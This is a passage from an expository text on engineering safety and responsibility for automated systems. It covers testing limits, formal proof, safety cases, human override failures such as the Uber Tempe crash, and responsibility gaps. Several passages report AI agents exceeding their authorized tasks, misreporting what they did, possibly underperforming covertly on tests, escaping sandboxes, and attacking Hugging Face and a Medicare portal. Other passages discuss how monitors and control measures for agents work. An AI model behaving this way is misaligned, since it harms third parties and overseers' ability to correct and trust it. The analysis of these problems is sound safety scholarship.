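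The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Driving a robot for 30,000 hours on empty pavements does not show that it fails at most once in 10,000 hours on a crowded campus.

Engineers who reject this pessimism can argue that they also rely on safeguards other than testing, such as redundancy. For instance, two teams can write the same program separately, and the machine can stop if the results differ. If each version fails on one input in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in 100 million. However, the two teams may find the same inputs difficult. If 1% of the inputs that cause one version to fail also cause the other to fail, both will fail on one input in a million, a hundred times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for such rare failures, and that informal arguments for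 it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

Their argument is weaker against redundancy like the Therac-20's, where the backup was a simple physical device. A race condition in a program gives no reason to expect a latch to stick, and engineers can test the latch separately. But this protection may be getting rarer. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson wrote that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

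Engineers can also cite evidence about how a team developed a program, such as a simple design, independent reviews, and the team's record with similar programs. This is real evidence, so a passenger would be right to prefer the careful team's software even if nobody could test either program for long enough to confirm its failure rate. But the evidence has to make up for how little testing can show. Someone who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees 10,000 hours without a failure, should expect a 50% chance of another 10,000 hours without one. The chance of a billion hours without one is about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who is confident of a billion hours after such a test must get nearly all of that confidence from what they know about the team and its methods.

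*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the mathematician Bev Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

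### What proof adds

Testers cannot avoid the problem by trying every case. If the right action for a robot depends on 300 independent yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the light is green and whether someone is behind the robot, there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years, and each further condition would double that time.

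A proof can cover all the cases at once by reasoning about what they have in common. Suppose the last step in a radiation program compares the requested dose with a limit. If the request is higher than the limit, the program delivers the limit, and otherwise it delivers the request. Either way, the dose is no higher than the limit. This short argument covers every number an operator could type, however many conditions the program checked before that step.

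Real programs are seldom easy to prove correct. Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. With a final check on the dose, for example, they need to examine only two lines of code instead of the whole program. Larger proofs generally require a computer's help, and people may then have to trust calculations they can't inspect, as in Moor's example of the four-color theorem.

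The proof about the dose also assumes that the limit is right for the patient, that the machine delivers the dose the program orders, and that no other part of the program changes the number after the check. A race condition can cause such a change. Engineers could extend the proof to cover the other parts of the program, and perhaps the electronics, but at some point they have to rely on a measurement or a medical judgment.

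The specification may also be wrong. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody considered, and that the Therac-25 was unusual because it involved coding errors. A program that provably meets a specification that omits a situation will do the wrong thing every time that situation arises.

In October 1960 an early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack on the United States. Its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The officer in command at the North American defense headquarters had the report checked, and after 15 to 20 minutes it proved false. Henry Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, uses the incident to argue against launching missiles automatically on warning of an attack. He argues that even faultless software and hardware would not be enough,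 because the designers would have to describe in advance every circumstance that could affect the decision. He adds that a simulation would not reveal what they had missed, just as the one at Three Mile Island did not.

Thompson objects to automatic decisions only where the situations are too complex to list and the first mistake may be irreparable. A billing program that sends someone a demand for £0.00 has also applied its rule in a situation its designers missed, but the company can apologize and correct the rule.

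He applies the same argument to the safety systems of nuclear power stations, and concludes that reliable automatic ones are impossible, "not ever". This goes too far. A missile system has no safe default, because both launching by mistake and failing to respond to a real attack could be catastrophic, but designers can make a reactor shut down whenever its readings leave a narrow range that they understand well, without needing to know why the readings have changed. Such a rule will sometimes shut the reactor down unnecessarily, and the reactor will still need cooling afterwards, but an incomplete list of circumstances does much less harm if the machine stops whenever something outside the list happens.

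### When nobody writes the rules

In the cases so far, a person has written the program and can at least try to state what it should do. With a neural network, engineers choose the structure, the training data, and a measure of success. Training then sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Engineers often use this method because they cannot write the specification. For instance, nobody knows how to define a pedestrian by the brightness of the pixels in a camera image.

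Engineers can still prove some things about a trained network. For a particular photograph of a pedestrian, they can sometimes prove that no slight change in brightness will make the network classify it as something else. But that proof covers only images almost identical to the photograph, and not, for example, an image of a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. To prove what the network will do with such images, they would need a definition of all the images that show pedestrians, which they didn't have to begin with.

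It is often more useful to leave the network unproved and add a simpler safeguard. An ordinary program could stop the robot whenever a rangefinder detects an object less than two meters ahead, regardless of the network's output for the camera image. Engineers can specify, prove and test that program in the traditional way. The Therac-20's interlocks were based on the same idea, which works where people can define the danger by something a device can measure.

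It is much harder to define the danger from an AI model that works on a computer for hours on a user's behalf. Such a model can write programs, send messages and look things up. A command that is harmless in one task may be unauthorized in another, and no instrument measures whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted.

Documents published in 2026 by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show that it relies largely on tests to check such models and acknowledges that the tests miss things. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that employees trying out a model for long tasks saw kinds of failure that its existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. Repairing a model after each surprise is sensible, but AECL did the same with the Therac-25,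 and Leveson and Turner's warning about the next bug applies to both.

In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety tests of its most advanced model. In the revised card, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also mentions evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may detect signs that it is being tested. According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that it would probably not notice if the model covertly underperformed on a test.

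This is a more serious problem than a shortage of testing time. The 3/*r* rule works because a machine fails about as often per hour of testing as per hour of use. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, engineers may learn little about its failure rate in use, however many tests they run. The checkers programs that worried Wiener did not have this problem, because they played the same way whether or not anyone was assessing them.

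OpenAI therefore also limits what a model can reach while its behavior is uncertain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that OpenAI trains its most advanced models in closed computing environments called *sandboxes*, without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out of them. A sandbox is somewhat like the Therac-20's interlocks, but a model may search for a way around it, which the Therac-20's program did not do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone for highly capable models.

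### Safety cases

No single method is enough for these systems, so people must combine several kinds of incomplete evidence and judge whether together they are sufficient. A *safety case* is a way of doing this openly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them before anyone proposed them for AI.

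A safety case starts with a claim about safety and divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence. In a safety case for the Therac-25, AECL might have claimed that no patient would receive more than a certain dose. To support this, it would have had to show, among other things, that a programming error could not cause an overdose. A reader who asked for the evidence would have found an unexplained probability and 2,700 hours of use. A safety case makes such a gap easier to see if the reader is free to object, but it does not produce the missing evidence.

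The definition includes "a given context" because safety depends on context. Code that was acceptably safe in the Therac-20 was not acceptably safe in the Therac-25. An AI model's context can change more easily, since a customer can connect the same model to a calendar one day and to a company's bank account the next.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before a model is finished. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star" because it thinks new and complex behavior at each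 level of capability makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal departs from the traditional view that engineers can safely discover failures at any point before release. AECL could have run the Therac-25 at a lethal dose in an empty room without hurting anyone. An AI agent that escapes its sandbox during training can do damage outside the laboratory before it is released, so developers need some of the evidence before they continue training.

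The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarizes the guidelines. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track how often it recognizes that it is being tested, and stop if that exceeds set limits. They should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and use monitoring that automatically pauses a run before it leads to harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens once employees or customers use the model.

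### Deciding not to release

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It did worse in both respects than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe.

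Testers can justify withholding a model much more easily than releasing one. If a model exceeds its authorization in one task out of 50, then by the 3/*r* rule, testers who run about 150 tasks have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. To show that a model does so in at most one task in a million, they would need to run about three million tasks without a violation and judge every one correctly, and the model would have to behave in the tests as it does in use. So OpenAI could have good grounds for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra without being able to prove that any other model is safe.

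Withholding a machine is also the only means of control that doesn't require understanding how it works. The engineers need to notice that the model exceeds its authorization, but they don't have to explain why. This applies the restrictive reading of the control claim, although OpenAI required only that the model be good enough at staying within its task. That is a much lower standard than full control, which would require someone to foresee everything the model would do.

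The decision was expensive but temporary. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. In October it resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, which it had paused after an agent got around its internet restrictions. KSL reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company now barred internet access during this training. On November 17 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release to customers.

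The company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine the results of those reviews. AECL, too, assessed its own machine, the Therac-25. After the accidents, the physicist J. A. Rawlinson suggested that an independent panel analyze the safety of every new type of accelerator before hospitals in a jurisdiction used it. Leveson and Turner quote his proposal and note that users found the Therac-25's problems and forced AECL to respond.

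OpenAI has since moved some way toward a common standard. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from December 1. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do, which OpenAI finds harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would also base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores on this measure because the company calculates them with internal code.

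## Control in operation: supervision and override

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because customers were not yet using it. Once a machine is in use, its makers often try to keep control by having someone watch it and giving that person an *override*, the power to stop or reverse what it is doing. Arizona requires such a person for delivery robots, and the European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Moor rejected the maxim that people must always be able to override a computer, but his argument assumed that their interventions made driving more dangerous. Whether an override helps depends largely on what the person using it can do in the time available.

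### Four steps

To use an override, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do, and act before harm occurs. The remote operator of a delivery robot can fail at any of these steps. She may be watching another robot when a child steps behind this one. She may see the child but assume that the robot will stop. She may realize that it won't, then hesitate between braking and steering. Or she may decide to brake but do it half a second too late.

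If each of the four steps in an override succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the override works only 81% of the time. The steps also have to fit into the same few seconds, so an operator who is slow to notice the problem has less time for the rest, and a better brake doesn't help if she fails to notice it at all.

Even trained people who notice a problem at once may not understand it. In 2009 Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without them and handed control to the pilots. As Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, one of them pulled back on the stick, raising the nose until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose was soon so high that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid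 and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed, so the right action seemed to cause the alarm. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had working controls and, for at least the first minute, enough height to recover.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why supervisors tend to fail when people most need them. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but the operators still have to do whatever the designers cannot work out how to automate, which is usually watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Automation thus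 removes the easy parts of the operators' job and makes the rest more difficult.

One reason is that skills fade. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots, overcorrects, and sends the output swinging around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do this may have become a novice again. She will also probably take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time were relying on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack those skills.

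A supervisor also lacks a feel for what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get this feel. Someone who has to take over within seconds must decide with much less information.

Supervisors also have trouble staying attentive, and the better a machine works, the duller it is to supervise. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. The half hour is best read as a rough guide for very dull displays, since a person watching a busy street has more to hold her attention.

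Her deepest objection is that even a perfectly attentive supervisor cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, it is odd to make human judgment the test.

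Bainbridge's paper is a short review of other people's findings, so it does not establish how often supervisors fail. Researchers have since tried to measure this.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. It produces two kinds of error. People overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or they follow the machine's recommendation although other evidence shows that it is wrong.

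In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people rely on an automatic aid even when other instruments show that it is wrong. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges, which were correct throughout. Half of the students also had an automatic aid that told them when a gauge required action. On six occasions the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed. Students with the aid missed about 41% of these problems, while students without it missed about 3%. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it about 65% of the time.

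A machine's mistakes can mislead even experienced professionals, though perhaps less than they would mislead students. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. A hospital that relied on its most experienced radiologists to catch these mistakes would still have missed about half of them.

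Ihsan Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, along with recommendations from ChatGPT that the physicians were free to ignore. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the other, after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the drop on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points.

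The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it does not show how much the training helped. Still, its results make it unlikely that a short course is enough. These experiments also used machines that were wrong far more often than a company would tolerate in a product. In real use, people would encounter errors less often and, if Bainbridge is right, would be less ready for them.

### Tempe, March 2018

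On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber's procedures required her to monitor the road and the software, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

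| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the bottom of the center console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and places her outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second | Is looking down |
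| About 1 | Is still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. This omission was foreseeable, because Uber trained its operators to deal with such pedestrians, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

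Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If, after the delay, braking as hard as the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator to brake hard in that case, but did not alert her when the delay began.

The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency brakes, but Uber's system switched them off whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency brakes avoided her in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 miles per hour in the rest. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally,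 so the result may somewhat overstate how well the brakes would have worked. However, a separate British test with a crash dummy also found that a standard car of this model would stop in time or slow down significantly.

Vasquez failed at the first step. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore respond to an alert that came in time, but the alert before the crash gave her only a fifth of a second.

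A law journal article on the case, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Uber required one person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, which is a different task and in some ways harder than responding instantly. Uber's cars had traveled that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software driving. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. The NTSB found that this removed a safeguard, because a second person can spot a hazard and reminds the first to pay attention.

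### The moral crumple zone

A year after the crash, an Arizona prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (WAMC, *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self driving car*, 2019). In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offense of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers said that the television show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023). If so, she was still looking away from the road, though partly at material her employer had given her to read.

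Before Vasquez was charged, Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, had named this pattern the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish noted that within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief was suggesting that Uber was probably not at fault and declining to rule out charges against the operator.

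Her clearest example is the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full during the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. The pilots of Flight 447 also took much of the blame, though Airbus had already recognized that ice could block the airspeed sensors and had begun replacing them on other planes.

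Vasquez fits the description less well because she had the power to stop the car, and watching the road was the central part of her job. Somebody who had been watching and still failed to see Herzberg would fit it better. Vasquez was not merely a scapegoat, but her fault does not account for the whole accident. Under Miller's rules, responsibility is not a zero-sum game, so her negligence does not reduce anyone else's responsibility.

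The people at Uber had more control over the risk than Vasquez did, and they had evidence that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use and dismissed nine. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. A prosecutor may have good reasons to charge one person and not a company, since a conviction requires proof of particular acts and states of mind, but that decision does not settle who was morally responsible.

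Elish also asks why some operators escape blame. In the Therac-25 accidents, the press blamed the computer. The technicians could have learned of the overdoses only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had already pointed to the manufacturer. This suggests that people most readily blame an operator when she had some control and they hear about the accident before anyone has examined the design. An override can therefore make matters worse for the operator by giving her just enough control to look guilty, even if nobody could reasonably have used it in time.

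### Too many actions to check

Vasquez supervised one car. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported running 30,000 agents at once in 2026. If each agent took one important action a minute and a person needed 30 seconds to check each action, checking them all would require 15,000 reviewers working around the clock. With 40-hour weeks, the company would need about 63,000 reviewers, before allowing for breaks or holidays.

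The result depends on the assumptions. If each agent takes an important action only once every ten minutes, 1,500 reviewers at a time are enough. If a proper check takes five minutes, which seems more realistic for a change to a complicated program, the number rises to 150,000.

Checking a random 1% of actions would need only 150 reviewers at a time under the original assumptions. This works well for finding repeated mistakes, because an agent that makes the same mistake 500 times has a better than 99% chance of being caught at least once. But reviewers would have only a 1% chance of seeing a single disastrous action, and quite possibly only after the damage was done.

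A company can instead have a program monitor the agents and send suspicious actions to people. Suppose one action in a million is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and one in 1,000 harmless ones. It would flag about 30 actions a minute, which 15 reviewers could handle. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be for a harmful action, so a reviewer checking 120 flags an hour would see a harmful action about every nine hours, or less than once per shift. The monitor would reduce the number of reviewers from 15,000 to 15, but each would have the kind of job that Bainbridge thought people could not do well. It is doubtful that someone clicking through 120 flags an hour has *meaningful human control*, a standard that some critics prefer to full control.

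### Learning of it afterwards

In two incidents at OpenAI in 2026, people had no chance to use an override because they did not know there was anything to stop. In one, the company's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

The other delay was longer. On June 18, an OpenAI agent opened files in a portal belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later.

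OpenAI could have shut down its agents at any point during both incidents. Like Wiener's patient with ataxia, it had the strength to act but no signal to act on. A faster way to stop the agents would not have helped, but an alarm might have, if someone had defined what should trigger it and whoever received it had taken it seriously.

Two incidents cannot show how often supervision fails, because an agent that someone stops in time seldom makes the news. They do show that a company with strong reasons to watch its agents can miss a serious intrusion for weeks. After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI could still investigate, change its safeguards and pause training, but such measures give a company control over what its agents do next, not over what they do before it finds out.

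### Where supervision works

The case for supervision is stronger than these failures suggest. As Bainbridge acknowledged, people are good at solving unfamiliar problems when they have time to think. If a process changes slowly, an operator may have several minutes to work out what is happening before shutting it down. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the machine can do it automatically and wait for her. Intervening often also helps by keeping her in practice. Elish points out that highly automated aircraft, with pilots still on board, have made air travel much safer overall. A crash like that of Flight 447 is evidence against a particular way of dividing work between the pilots and the autopilot, but only weak evidence against having either.

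Some overrides look like failures in the statistics but are not. The NTSB describes one case, among 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars, in which an oncoming vehicle had entered the test car's lane. The operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This counts as a crash after an override, but without the override the two vehicles may well have collided head-on.

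*Training* can preserve some of the skill that automation erodes. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if this was impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted operators to practice general problem-solving strategies instead of memorizing a response to each known fault. It would make little sense to train people only to follow instructions and then rely on them in situations the instructions don't cover. She concluded that operators of the most reliable machines may need the most expensive training, because they get so little practice on the job. Companies that automate to save on staff are unlikely to welcome that expense.

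*Pacing* means making a machine work at a speed, and by methods, that a person can follow, even if this is less efficient. For AI agents, a company could make every irreversible action wait for approval. Suppose 30,000 agents each take one important action a minute, and one in 10,000 of those actions is irreversible. They would produce three requests a minute, so with 30 reviewers on duty, each request could get ten minutes of review. That is enough time to examine the evidence and not just the agent's account of it, which should reduce automation bias. It is difficult to decide which actions need approval. Deleting the only copy of a file obviously does, but an agent can also do lasting harm by reading a file it should never have opened, and for some agents most actions are file reads.

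With *staged autonomy*, a machine starts in conditions where a person can still correct its mistakes, and its makers relax those conditions as evidence of its competence accumulates. Uber did something like this when it resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 miles per hour. At the braking rate that police measured for the Tempe car, stopping from that speed would take about 1.2 seconds, compared with 2.1 seconds from 44 miles per hour. Uber also put two people in each car again, limited driving to four hours per shift with a break after two, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

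These changes address the noticing step and would probably have caught Vasquez's behavior long before she reached Herzberg. But under staged autonomy, each stage without an accident is a reason to trust the machine more, and the NTSB notes that people are worse at detecting failures in a system that rarely fails. A company that moves to a higher speed or a harder task because of a good safety record should therefore assume that its supervisors have become less attentive, and check whether they have.

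Uber also made changes after the crash that did not depend on anyone's attention. It left Volvo's emergency brakes on, removed the one-second delay, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. This agrees with Bainbridge's advice on faults that develop within seconds. A person cannot deal with these, so the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process at all. This is the restrictive reading of the control claim, but Bainbridge applies it only to machines that can do unacceptable harm faster than a person can react. She would have let a slow machine run under human supervision, but only if the supervisor knew how to run it by hand.

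## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

A supervisor who could not have stopped a machine in time has an excuse when it injures someone. If the machine kept learning after it left the factory, its engineers may also have an excuse, because they could not have known what it would learn. In 2004 Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel argued in *The responsibility gap* that with some machines everyone involved has a good excuse. A *responsibility gap* is a case in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

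Such gaps would threaten the responsibility claim, because people would no longer be responsible for everything artifacts do. People also want the control claim to be true largely because they want to avoid these gaps.

### From candles to Mars

Matthias starts with ordinary devices. An operator knows from a manual or common knowledge what a device will do in normal use, and this gives her control over it. She is responsible if she burns down her house with a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't normally explode. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

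He then imagines that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It films each stretch of ground, records how hard it was to cross, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. It still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and correctly programmed, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gained on Mars.

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
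2. The maker of a machine that learns during use cannot predict or sufficiently control what it will do.
3. The operator cannot do so either.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, for some of what such machines do, it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias does not think society can avoid the conclusion by giving up learning machines, because he considers tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis too complicated for fixed programs. He therefore thinks moral practice and the law will have to change. He mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together, but the law can make a company pay even when it is not at fault, so the harder question is whether anyone deserves blame.

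### How the programmer's control shrinks

In a traditional program, the programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct any of them, so Matthias holds her responsible for every error. She has slightly less control over an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from a list of facts and rules, because it may search through them in an order she does not know. But she can still read and change each rule. MYCIN, the program Moor discussed, was an expert system.

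A neural network contains no rules to read, so people find out what it has learned by giving it test inputs and watching the results. If training stops before the network goes into use, users at least get the network that was tested. A network that keeps learning during use may change after it passes its tests, so the results may no longer hold.

A machine that uses reinforcement learning also has to make mistakes, because it cannot discover which actions work without trying some that don't. Matthias gives the example of 16 elevators in a 90-floor building. During a week-long conference on floor 34, they should learn to wait there when idle, and after the conference they should learn not to. If an engineer prevented every error, the elevators could not learn to adapt in this way.

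Two further steps reduce the programmer's control. In genetic programming, software produces many candidate programs, then keeps and recombines the most successful, so no person wrote the final program. And a machine that acts far from its maker may do harm long before the maker hears about it, as OpenAI's agent did in the Medicare portal.

At each step, people lose control over particular actions, but they may still control what the machine is able to learn. For example, a company that lets a robot learn its own routes can fix its top speed in ordinary code.

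### Soldiers who have surrendered

Sparrow (2007) makes a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* and defends the premise that the machine cannot be responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers after they have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

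In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers of an autonomous military aircraft for its attacks only if they were negligent. They may have warned the military that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

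The commanding officer is a more natural candidate to hold responsible. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. But Sparrow argues that if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its decision without determining it, so he would be punished for a decision that was not his.

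The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and that punishment requires suffering. For a machine to qualify, he says, people would have to be able to feel that they had seriously wronged it if they punished it and then found it was innocent. He does not expect any machine to meet this condition in the foreseeable future. If one did, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending it to war in place of soldiers.

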